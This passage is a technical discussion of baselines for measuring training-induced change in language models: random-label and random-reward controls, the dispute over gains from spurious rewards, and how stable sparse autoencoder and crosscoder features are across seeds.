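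Using the base model's own answers as labels requires almost no memorising, because the model already prefers them. This control shows the effect of the format and the extra training steps by themselves. Always training the model on its preferred answer also makes it more confident, so the control isn't completely neutral.

Zhang and colleagues also shuffled only some of the pairs. The more pairs they left intact, the more the student's change pointed in the same direction as the teacher's. Such a trend is better evidence than a single control because one odd run is less likely to produce it. Goerttler and Obermayer's partial randomness serves the same purpose.

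### Which similarity scores detect random labels

A random-label control is useful only if the similarity score can distinguish models trained on real labels from models trained on random ones. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 scores for this ability in *ReSi*. They trained groups of five models on true labels, on completely random labels and, in some cases, on mixtures with 25%, 50% or 75% random labels. A good score should rate two models from the same group as more alike than two from different groups. They measured how well each score did this with the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every same-group pair ranks above every other pair.

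The table gives results for a network that classifies nodes in a graph (GraphSAGE), a language model (BERT, trained to recognise sentiment) and an image classifier (ResNet18). All the results are from the last layer before the output.

| Score | GraphSAGE | BERT | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| PWCCA | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Procrustes, centred and scaled to equal size | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
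| Procrustes, centred only | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Cosine after the best rotation | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.45 |

The chance level for these figures is about 0.44 with two groups and 0.17 with five, because that is the share of pairs that come from the same group.

The two versions of Procrustes applied to BERT differ only in whether they first scale the activations to the same overall size. Scaling reduces the result from 0.86 to 0.49, so random labels must have changed the size of the activations consistently. CKA also ignores overall size, which may be why it does only moderately well here, although it ranks first for language models across the benchmark's six tests. A study with a random-label arm should therefore report the size of the activations alongside CKA.

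A score can get a low figure even when it detects the effect. Suppose models trained on true labels all resemble each other, while each model trained on random labels resembles no other model. A score that captured this perfectly would still get only about 0.69 with two groups, because a perfect result requires the random-label models to form a cluster too. The BERT test was also harder than a test on sibling runs would be, because the models differed in pretraining seed as well as labels.

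### Wrong labels in language models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million weights), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion) on sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, with 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels corrupted. For question answering and translation, the study replaced the correct answer or sentence with an unrelated one. Other runs kept the labels and put typing or grammatical errors into the inputs.

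Wrong labels did by far the most damage. With 40% of the labels wrong, sentiment accuracy fell from 94% to 58% in Qwen2 and from 91% to 76% in GPT-2, while errors in the inputs made almost no difference. The early layers usually stayed similar to those of a model fine-tuned on clean labels, and the later layers diverged. Attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, changed little.

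The study also measured a seed baseline, in which two clean runs with different seeds had a CKA of at least 0.890. The CKA between clean and noisy runs was only 0.11 to 0.42, so variation between clean runs can't explain the drop. But noisy runs vary much more. With 40% wrong labels, Llama 2 reached a sentiment accuracy of 95.7%, 83.5% or 27.2% depending on the seed. If the noisy models also differ this much internally, a large part of their distance from the clean model could be specific to each run. Comparing noisy runs with each other would show how much.

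The main experiments on GPT-2 flipped the labels of examples chosen for their influence on the model, so the wrong labels were not entirely random either. Accuracy was 75.5% with these flips and 82.3% when the same number of labels were flipped at random. All the similarity scores compare noisy models with clean ones, and none compares either with the pretrained model. It therefore remains open whether wrong labels move a language model further from its base than correct ones do, as random labels did in the image classifiers.

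Accuracy alone would have missed some of the change. In Qwen2 trained with 40% wrong sentiment labels, final-layer CKA was 0.26 on reviews whose predicted sentiment changed, and only 0.61 even on reviews whose prediction stayed the same.

### Coin-flip rewards

In reinforcement learning, the equivalent control gives rewards regardless of the answer. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write $G$ answers to each question and gives each one a reward $r_i$, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. It then converts the rewards into advantages:

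$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses rewards decided by coin flips. If three of eight answers get a 1 and the rest get a 0, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 1.29 for each answer that got a 1 and −0.77 for each that got a 0. These eight advantages add up to zero. Each answer's advantage also averages zero over many coin flips, because swapping all the ones and zeros gives an equally likely outcome with every sign reversed.

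A group gives no signal if all its rewards are the same. For eight coin flips, the chance of this is

$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^8=\tfrac1{128},$$

or 0.8%. True rewards often do much worse. If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, all eight answers will be right in 43% of groups. A coin-flip arm can therefore make many more effective updates than the real run, and may move further for that reason alone. To avoid this, one could shuffle the real rewards within each group. The average and standard deviation would stay the same, and so would the number of groups without a signal.

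Training on random rewards still changes the model's weights, even though the advantages average zero. In every group whose rewards aren't all equal, the advantages have an average square of 1, just as they do with true rewards. Each update therefore moves the weights, and these movements don't cancel exactly. Adam also scales up small gradients, so the weights can drift far at random.

Random updates can also have a consistent effect on how varied a model's answers are. If a model chooses between two options with equal probability, its choices are already as varied as possible, so an update toward either option makes them less varied. Chen and colleagues calculate that small random updates reduce variety on average if the first option's probability is between 17.6% and 82.4%, and increase it otherwise.

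Clipping adds another asymmetry. GRPO often limits how far an update can raise a token's probability, typically to 1.2 times its previous value. A token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while one at 90% never reaches the limit because no probability exceeds 100%. This could favour what the model already tends to write, even if the rewards are random.

### The dispute over reported gains

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that training with random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math's performance on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, but did not do the same for several other model families. According to Chen and colleagues, Shao's group attributed the gains to clipping. Wu and colleagues found that the model had probably seen the test problems in pretraining, and suggested that training reinforced memorised answers. Oertell and colleagues attributed the gains to quirks of the algorithm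 and the evaluation, and found that random rewards could also make models worse.

Chen and colleagues tested the clipping explanation by switching clipping off. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping also affected at most 0.2% of tokens, so it is unlikely to be the source of the gains. Clipping made the model's answers less varied, while training without it made them more varied.

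Their own explanation is that strong models lose less when the rewards are wrong, but this loss is relative to training on correct rewards. With coin-flip rewards, correct answers get an average advantage of zero however strong the model is, so a smaller loss doesn't explain why accuracy would rise.

They also argue that leaked test problems can't account for the gains, because a distilled Llama model improved while a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model did not. The smaller model's lack of improvement does suggest that leaked problems are not enough. However, Chen and colleagues describe the Llama model's base and teacher as contaminated too, so its improvement doesn't show that a model can gain without leaked problems.

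Newly generated problems provide better evidence on this point. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used synthetic arithmetic problems and successive checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-weight model. At the end of its main pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. On average, training with true rewards raised this by 79.5 percentage points, and training with random rewards raised it by 4.3. After pretraining on another 5 billion tokens of more selective text, the model solved 13.5% before any reward training, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

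Four of the eight runs produced most of that average gain, ending between 59% and 77.5%. The average effect of random rewards also varied across twelve checkpoints from this later phase, from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points at only three. A single random-reward run is therefore a poor null baseline for accuracy, and may be an equally poor one for internal change.

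Mao and colleagues prove that coin-flip rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Changing the answer key would not change the range of possible training runs. This result no longer holds if someone picks the most accurate run, because measuring accuracy requires the answer key. Average scores across runs are therefore more informative than the highest scores.

The gains must then come from something the model can already do. Mao and colleagues trained both checkpoints on the same stored answers and random rewards. With one set of answers, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. With the other set, they gained 13.7 and 2.9. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. A checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached up to 68.5% if the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never exceeded 23% without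 it. Mao and colleagues accept that the model may simply have learned to produce its answers more reliably. Random rewards, like random labels, therefore do not provide a floor for measuring change.

### What random rewards change inside a model

Chen and Mao and their colleagues mostly measured accuracy and the variety of answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on "spurious" rewards, a term that covers random rewards, rewards for format alone and rewards for wrong answers. On MATH-500, training made the correct answers more predictable to the model but the full text less predictable. In Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2, both became less predictable. These measurements come from training with rewards for wrong answers, which can push a model consistently in one direction, so they may not apply to random rewards.

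To find where the change was, Yan and colleagues restored the base model's weights a few layers at a time, replacing only the MLP blocks, which process each token separately. On MATH-500 problems they considered leaked, restoring layers 18 to 20 reduced accuracy from 98% to 86%, while restoring layers 21 and 22 reduced it by 6 points. The base model scored 78%, so restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained. On LiveMathBench, which has no leaked problems, accuracy stayed at 70% whichever layers they restored.

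The choice of problems weakens this evidence. Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model's score of 78% on these problems is surprisingly high, and suggests that some of them changed from wrong to right by chance. The layer tests also did not include a Qwen model trained on correct rewards, which might depend on the same layers.

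No published study seems to have compared how far true and random rewards move the activations of the same base model. Training with both would also give a stricter baseline than chance for the overlap between the sets of weights that different reinforcement learning runs change.

A yoked control, a design from animal psychology, could make the real-reward and random-reward runs more equal. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained two copies of the small model Qwen3-0.6B on a game in which one sequence of two answers usually earned a reward. One copy's rewards depended on its own answers. The yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies therefore received the same number of rewards at the same times, which independent coin flips would not ensure.

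Yoking the rewards doesn't match the answers the copies give. The first copies gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds and the yoked copies in 634, so the two had also practised different things. In a second experiment, Schulz wrote all the answers in advance. Both copies in each pair trained on the same answers in the same order, with the same number of rewards per update, and differed only in which answers the rewards followed. The copies with meaningful rewards then learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. Over the first eight updates, their average probability of giving the correct sequence rose by 8.7 percentage points more than that of the other copies.

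In the first experiment, Schulz could predict the difference in learning speed from the weights before the new task began, using a linear approximation of each copy. The approximation combined the copy's current answers with a description of how a training step would change them. The current answers alone predicted almost no advantage, while swapping the descriptions between the two copies reversed the predicted advantage. Meaningful rewards had therefore changed something inside the model that wasn't visible in its answers. Yoked copies learned the new task about as fast as copies without any reward training, so by this measure uninformative rewards came close to an empty control. The experiments trained only the MLP blocks in the last four of 28 layers, for 64 updates, which is far less than a full run of reinforcement learning.

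## How much sparse dictionaries differ when they are retrained

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on a base model and another on its fine-tuned version, and 28% of the features match. Two SAEs trained on the base model alone might match no better, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the other 72%. Published match rates between two dictionaries of the *same* model range from about 1% to 93%, so a rate from another study is a poor substitute for one measured on the base model itself.

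### Dictionary size

The 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama 3 8B comes from two SAEs with 131,000 features each. Both were trained on the same text in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose used the strict count, pairing the features once by encoder and once by decoder. In the smaller Pythia-160M, features that got the same partner both times had an average cosine of 0.72, while those that got two different partners averaged 0.33. Disagreement between the two pairings is therefore a good sign that a feature has no real counterpart.

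The two SAEs for Pythia-160M had 32,768 features each and shared 42% of them. The share of features without a match fell only slowly with more seeds. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight, and this share seemed to level off well above zero.

An unmatched feature can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description predicted where the feature would be active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature's assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. A researcher who found the first feature only in a fine-tuned model might easily conclude that fine-tuning had taught the model about court citations.

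Small dictionaries are far more reproducible. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-feature SAE on a reasoning model's activations, averaged within each sentence. They retrained it five times and compared all ten pairs of runs. On average, 14 of the 15 features matched. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports match rates for three larger sizes.

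| Study | Features per dictionary | Match rate between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | 15 | 93.3% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 91.8% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |

The studies used different models and matching rules, so comparisons across the table are only suggestive. But Paulo and Belrose changed only the dictionary size in a test on Pythia-160M, and the rate fell as the dictionary grew.

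A 15-feature dictionary gives a very precise baseline, but only for coarse changes. It sorts sentences into broad kinds of reasoning step, so a training stage could change a great deal within each kind without moving any of the 15 feature directions.

The percentage of reproducible features can also fall while their number rises. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*) trained pairs of transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that predict an MLP block's output from its input, with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. With about 32,000 features, 9,800 (30%) had a close match in the other run. With about a million, 22,000 (2%) did. At most sizes, more than half of the shared features were near copies of single neurons in the MLP block. The layer has only 20,480 neurons, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, which may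 be why the number of shared features grew so slowly.

A match rate that counts all features equally also ignores how much each one is used. In the million-feature transcoders, the 2% of features with a match produced 13.7% of all activations. A study of training stages should therefore report both an unweighted match rate and one weighted by activity.

### Sparsity and training data

The number of features that may be active at once affects stability as much as the total number of features does. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 8,192 features on a middle layer of Pythia-70M, using three seeds and a billion tokens. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. About 64% of features were stable with 64 active per token, about 56% with 128, and only 3.4% with 256.

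Most of the features in the last case were dead, meaning they were almost never active. But only about 16% of the live features were stable, so dead features explain only part of the collapse. Such a dictionary would be nearly useless for comparing training stages, because hardly any features would match even if the network had not changed between them.

More training usually makes retrained dictionaries more alike. Among the features in Lim and colleagues' 64-feature setting that were clearly stable or clearly unstable, the stable share rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at a billion. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 for up to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that almost never reappeared in other runs levelled off at about 8%.

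An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately even when its features haven't settled. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2.2% to 16.9% and then 28.9%. Reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference's at 5 million tokens and very close to it from 25 million on.

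They also proved that more data would make the dictionaries agree when both training runs approach the lowest possible loss and all dictionaries with that loss contain the same features, apart from their order. If two different dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, unlimited data can still leave one run with the first and another with the second.

SAEs used to compare stages should all have the same size, sparsity and number of training tokens. Otherwise, the match rate may be lower at the later stage only because its dictionary was trained on fewer tokens.

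### Features that reappear and features that don't

An average match rate leaves open whether every feature has a moderate chance of reappearing or whether some always do and others never. Gerasimov and colleagues answered this by training 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. They took one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other 95. If $X_i$ of these contain a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to feature $i$, its reappearance probability is about

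$$\hat p_i=\frac{X_i}{95}.$$

The mean was about 0.75, the usual best-match rate between two SAEs. It is higher than the 42% for Pythia-160M partly because this matching rule uses only decoder directions and allows several features to share a partner, and partly because the dictionaries are half the size.

Few individual features are close to the mean. About 52% were stable, with a probability of at least 0.95, and 10% were unstable, with a probability of at most 0.05. The stable share fell sharply when the experiment was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights. Interpretability scores, by contrast, can be high for random networks too.

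Stable features also contribute more to the SAE's reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction and measured how much worse it became, taking out four unstable features for every stable one. Stable features are active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the unstable features they removed accounted for about 1.6 times as many activations in total. Removing them still barely affected the reconstruction, while removing the stable ones made it considerably worse. The researchers then fed the damaged reconstructions back into GPT-2 and found the same difference in its next-word predictions.

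Stable and unstable features respond to different things. Among features with reliable descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features, such as one for words starting with "Tro", and in 11% of those for stable features. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions of unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. If a training stage lowers the match rate only among unstable features, the effect on the model's predictions may well be small.

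Unstable features still have some structure that persists across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that although the individual directions differ between seeds, together they span nearly the same region of activation space in each run. They also trained a classifier to recognise unstable features by their decoder directions, and it worked about as well on a different seed's dictionary as on the one it was trained on.

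Two training runs can produce dictionaries that span the same subspace but contain different directions. For example, suppose part of the activations lies in a ten-dimensional subspace and varies equally in all directions there. If ten features at right angles reconstruct this part with a certain error, rotating all ten within the subspace gives exactly the same error, because the rotated data have the same distribution. Both sets therefore score equally on the training objective, and which one a run learns depends on its starting weights. If two runs learn sets rotated at random relative to each other, the sets still span the same ten dimensions, but a feature in one has only about an 8% chance of having a cosine of 0.7 or more with at least one feature in the other.

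Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in the same plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time, but recovered the 20 in the plane only about a quarter of the time. Crowding many features into few dimensions is therefore enough to cause instability, though some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

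*How Small Can We Go?* (2026) provides a baseline for how much two subspaces should overlap. It retrained SAEs on compressed activations and examined the original features that no longer had a match. In all but one condition, the subspace of these lost features captured 88 to 93% as much of the new SAE's unmatched features as a subspace from the new SAE itself would. A random subspace captured 26 to 33%. The retrained SAEs therefore mostly used different directions to describe the same subspace. The same test could be used on features that disappear after a training stage.

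Lim and colleagues checked whether matched features were active on the same tokens and found a median correlation of 0.90 between their activations. But *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether removing a feature's match has the same effect on the model as removing the feature itself. In one layer of DINOv2, an image model, 208 of 512 strong matches failed this test. A feature that matches across two training stages may therefore have changed its role.

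### Correcting the match rate

The raw match rate between two stages reflects both the change in the model and the change caused by retraining the dictionary. We can measure the second effect and divide it out.

1. Train at least two SAEs on the base model and two on the later model. Use the same text and settings for all four, but a different seed for each.
2. Match the two base SAEs with each other. Suppose their rate $m_B$ is 0.30.
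3. Match the two SAEs of the later model with each other. Suppose their rate $m_F$ is 0.34.
4. Match every base SAE with every SAE of the later model, and average the four rates. Suppose this cross-stage rate $m_{BF}$ is 0.26.
5. Divide the cross-stage rate by the geometric mean of the other two:

$$\frac{m_{BF}}{\sqrt{m_B\,m_F}}=\frac{0.26}{\sqrt{0.30\times 0.34}}\approx 0.81.$$

After correction, features match across the stages 81% as often as they do within a stage. The uncorrected match rate of 26%, taken alone, would suggest that about three quarters of the features changed.

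Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate a lake's fish population from the overlap between two catches. Suppose each model has a fixed list of features, and each SAE finds a random selection of them. A feature from a base SAE then turns up in a later SAE only if it survived the training stage and the later SAE found it. If a share $c_B$ of the base model's features survive, the cross-stage rate is $c_B\,m_F$, so $c_B$ is 0.26/0.34, or 76%. By the same argument, the share of the later model's features that already existed in the base model is 0.26/0.30, or 87%. The ratio of 0.81 is the geometric mean of these two shares.

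Gerasimov and colleagues' results contradict the assumption that an SAE is equally likely to find any feature. In the extreme case, 30% of features would reappear in every run and the other 70% would never reappear. A training stage that replaced all of that 70% and left the rest unchanged would then give a ratio of exactly 1. The ratio mostly reflects the reproducible features, so a ratio of 0.81 doesn't mean that 19% of all features changed.

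The ratio also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, if retraining alone leaves matched features with a cosine of about 0.72, a slight rotation during fine-tuning would push many of them below the threshold and lower the ratio. If retraining leaves them at 0.95, a much larger rotation would go undetected. Requiring encoders as well as decoders to match has a similar effect to raising the threshold. In one experiment from *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, about 50% of live features matched by decoder alone, and about 35% matched when encoders also had to match. Plotting the ratio for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 would show whether a conclusion depends on the threshold.

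Paulo and Belrose found that features that appeared with every seed tended to be the most frequently active ones, while rare features tended to lack matches. If fine-tuning makes a feature rarer on the text used to train the SAEs, the later SAEs may no longer learn it, even though the model still has it. Comparing only features of similar frequency reduces this problem, as does training the SAEs on text where the relevant features are common in both models.

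Finally, the ratio needs an error margin, which depends more on the number of dictionaries than on the amount of text. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compared five SAEs of a tiny language model using its own similarity measure. Variation between seeds contributed a standard error of 0.0038, about twice the 0.0018 from the choice of documents.

With more dictionaries, one can run a permutation test, which randomly relabels the SAEs as "base" or "later" and recomputes the ratio for each relabelling. If the stage made no difference, the true labels should not give an unusually low ratio. With three SAEs per stage, there are only ten ways to split them into two equal groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. With four per stage, there are 35 ways, so the smallest is about 0.03.

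### When dictionaries share a starting point

A corrected ratio well above 1 suggests that something is wrong, because a model shouldn't resemble a changed version of itself more than it resembles itself. This seems to have happened in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which studied language models before and after pruning (setting some of their weights to zero). Two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds matched on only 1.1 to 3.9% of features, while 50 to 80% matched between an original model and a lightly pruned one.

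The paper takes this gap, a factor of 18 to 29, as confirmation that it is measuring real effects of pruning. A likelier explanation is that the SAEs for the original and pruned models started from the same random weights. The paper used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons. If the SAEs did share starting weights, the 50 to 80% is inflated and should be compared with the rate for two SAEs of the original model that also share a seed but are trained on the data in a different order, rather than with the low rate between different seeds.

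A shared initialization can still affect the trained dictionaries because many features hardly move during training, as Korznikov and colleagues observed for decoder directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this for encoders in one of their transcoder set-ups. Features that copied a neuron ended up unrelated to their initial directions, but the others still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to theirs, and some were above 0.8.

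Fel and colleagues (2025) introduced archetypal SAEs, which require each dictionary direction to stay close to a weighted average of typical activations, and reported that these dictionaries were more stable than ordinary ones. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traced the reported stability to shared starting directions. Every archetypal run started from the same cluster centres in the data, whereas the ordinary SAEs started at random.

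When Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary SAE for Pythia-160M the same fixed start, the average cosine distance between matched features in two runs fell from 0.200 to 0.112, below the archetypal version's 0.170. They then gave archetypal SAEs random starts, and after 50 million tokens these were still about twice as far apart as ordinary SAEs, by a slightly different measure. The fixed start therefore accounted for the stability, at least in this layer and in their small image experiment.

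One recommended check is to measure the distance between two runs throughout training. Independent runs should begin far apart and move closer as they learn the same features from the data. If the distance is near zero from the beginning, agreement at the end is not evidence that the features are real.

The starting weights are easy to overlook in published collections of SAEs. The developers of Gemma Scope, a large public set of SAEs for Gemma 2, told Paulo and Belrose that all of its SAEs used the same seed. The SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues compared across data budgets may also share a seed. In two of the three matched pairs they print as examples, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair), which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from unrelated weights. Their match rates are therefore probably higher than independent seeds would give.

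The order of the data matters too. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept it the same across seeds, and Lim and colleagues suspect this made their dictionaries easier to match. A study can fix or vary the order, as long as it does the same for comparisons within a stage and between stages.

A large mean activation can also inflate cosines. Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine of 0.36 between different cluster centres in Pythia-160M, because they all pointed partly towards the mean activation. After they subtracted the mean, the average cosine was practically zero. Subtracting each model's own mean before training the SAEs avoids this problem.

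### Testing the stable features one by one

Reappearance probabilities allow a more direct test than the ratio. The test counts how many of the features found in almost every SAE of the base model are missing from SAEs of the later model. If a feature normally appears in at least 95% of reruns, variation between reruns is unlikely to explain its absence.

For example, one could choose an anchor SAE, train 20 more on the base model, and keep the anchor features that recur in at least 19 of them. One could then train five SAEs on the later model and count a feature as vanished if it has no match in any of the five. A feature with a true reappearance probability of 0.95 would be missing from all five by chance about 3 times in 10 million. Gerasimov and colleagues found about 8,500 stable features in their GPT-2 layer, so practically none should vanish by chance.

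Because the stable features were selected for recurring often, their real probabilities of recurring are somewhat lower than they look. A feature that reappears only 90% of the time still has a 39% chance of recurring in at least 19 of 20 runs, so some of these features will pass as stable. Training five more SAEs on the base model, without using them in the selection, and counting how many stable features vanish from them corrects for this. If 5 features vanish from the base model's new SAEs and 600 from the later model's, then about 7% of 8,500 stable features vanished because of the stage.

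Even then, "vanished" only means that no direction in the new dictionary has a cosine of 0.7 or more with the old one. The feature may have rotated, split into several narrower features, or become active too rarely for the SAE to learn it. Running the same text through both models can help distinguish these cases, because a rotated feature should still have a counterpart that is active on the same tokens. Another option is to apply the base model's dictionary directly to the later model, which requires separate baselines.

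The test does not cover features that the stage added. Repeating the test in reverse, starting from the stable features of the later model, covers those. The test also leaves out unstable features. They have little effect on predictions, so omitting them may be acceptable unless the researcher is looking for something rare.

Training 31 SAEs takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues reduced the need for it by predicting which features are stable from six measurements on a single SAE. One was crowding, the average cosine between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Others included how often and how strongly the feature is active. Together, the six measurements ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 82% for crowding alone and 61% for frequency alone.

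Directions in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the reverse, since a crowded region seems to offer more freedom to rotate. They tested whether crowding makes accidental matches easier by rotating the second dictionary at random, which keeps its crowding but destroys any correspondence. No feature then had a match above 0.7. In real pairs, the second-closest direction was hardly ever active on the same tokens, so the matches were specific. The researchers suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that every run represents with many features.

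A predictor trained on Pythia-70M did almost as well on larger Pythia models as one trained on their own features. On GPT-2 it reached 77%, but only after the measurements were rescaled, while a predictor trained on GPT-2 itself reached 82%. It also transferred poorly from SAEs with little training to SAEs with much more, reaching about 70%. In a study of training stages, such a predictor could replace the 20 reruns that identify stable features, but the held-out SAEs would still be needed to measure how many of its choices are wrong.

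### Making dictionaries more stable

A dictionary that varies less between seeds makes it possible to detect smaller changes in the model. Apart from size, the main influence on this variation is how the SAE enforces sparsity. TopK, the version used in most of the experiments above, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. Older SAEs use a ReLU and a penalty on total activation. JumpReLU learns a separate cut-off for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several limits on the number of features. Gerasimov and colleagues compared these methods on the same layer of GPT-2.

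| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The SAE types that are more stable across retraining explain less of the variance. This tradeoff can be acceptable when comparing stages, unless the change of interest lies in the part that the SAE no longer reconstructs.

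Studies disagree about whether ReLU or TopK SAEs are more stable. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable, but Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite in some settings. They argue that researchers should treat consistency as a goal, and with carefully chosen settings their TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features. This is not a match rate, and many pairs could still be below 0.7. Different numbers of dead features may also explain part of the disagreement.

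Another method penalizes large weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, this raised the share of strictly matched features in Pythia-70M from under 2% to about 35% of live features. But the penalty also left most of the dictionary dead, with only 1,699 of 16,384 features still live in one setting. The number of matched features therefore rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. The paper suggests that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features might do as well, but does not test this.

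Gerasimov and colleagues avoided the trade-off by pooling features from several SAE runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It contained few unstable features and explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. During this training, some features drifted towards directions that reappear less often, presumably because those directions help with reconstruction.

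A pooled dictionary is built from several SAEs, so a study of two stages would need a separate set of SAEs for each model. Estimating how much pooled dictionaries vary would also require at least two dictionaries per stage, with no SAEs in common. If two dictionaries were built largely from the same SAEs, that overlap would make them agree, just as a shared starting point would.

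## Baselines for dictionaries shared between two models

Researchers can avoid matching features between two separate SAEs by training one dictionary on both stages, but this introduces a different error. An old feature can look new because the training objective favours assigning it to only one model, rather than because the other SAE happened to miss it. Retraining with another seed won't reveal this error, since every run has the same objective.

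### How shared features come to look exclusive

A crosscoder feature has one activation strength but a separate decoder direction for each model, and the relative decoder norm compares the lengths of the two directions. The base model's direction can have length zero even when the base model has the feature, although a zero length is meant to indicate that the feature is absent.

Minder and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Both come from the L1 penalty in the original crosscoder, which adds the following to the loss for every token:

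$$\lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\lVert d_i^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert\big).$$

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature is active with strength 1 and contributes a vector of length $c$ to a model's activations. The best decoder length $b$ minimises $(b-c)^2+\lambda b$, which gives

$$b=\max\big(c-\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\,0\big).$$

The penalty shortens every direction by the same amount. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, a contribution of 1 in the chat model becomes 0.7, and a contribution of 0.3 in the base model becomes 0. The relative decoder norm should be 0.77, below the cut-off for an exclusive feature, but it comes out as 1.

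The other artefact, latent decoupling, can affect features that are equally strong in both models. A shared feature with two directions of length 1 adds $2\lambda$ to the penalty when it is active. Two features that are active on the same tokens, one with only a base direction and one with only a chat direction, add the same amount and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with a cosine similarity of 1 between the two directions. Several other features together can also take the place of the base-only feature.

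Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK should reduce both problems. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest features across a batch of tokens, so a fixed number are active per token on average. It doesn't penalise length, so it doesn't push weak directions to zero. A decoupled pair also takes up two of the limited active slots, while a shared feature uses only one.

### Latent Scaling

To find out how many exclusive features are spurious, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a feature's chat direction and activation strengths, and finds the multiplier $\beta$ that makes them fit the base model's activations as closely as possible:

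$$\beta_i^{\mathrm{base}}=\frac{\sum_x f_i(x)\,\langle d_i^{\mathrm{chat}},a^{\mathrm{base}}(x)\rangle}{\lVert d_i^{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert^2\sum_x f_i(x)^2}.$$

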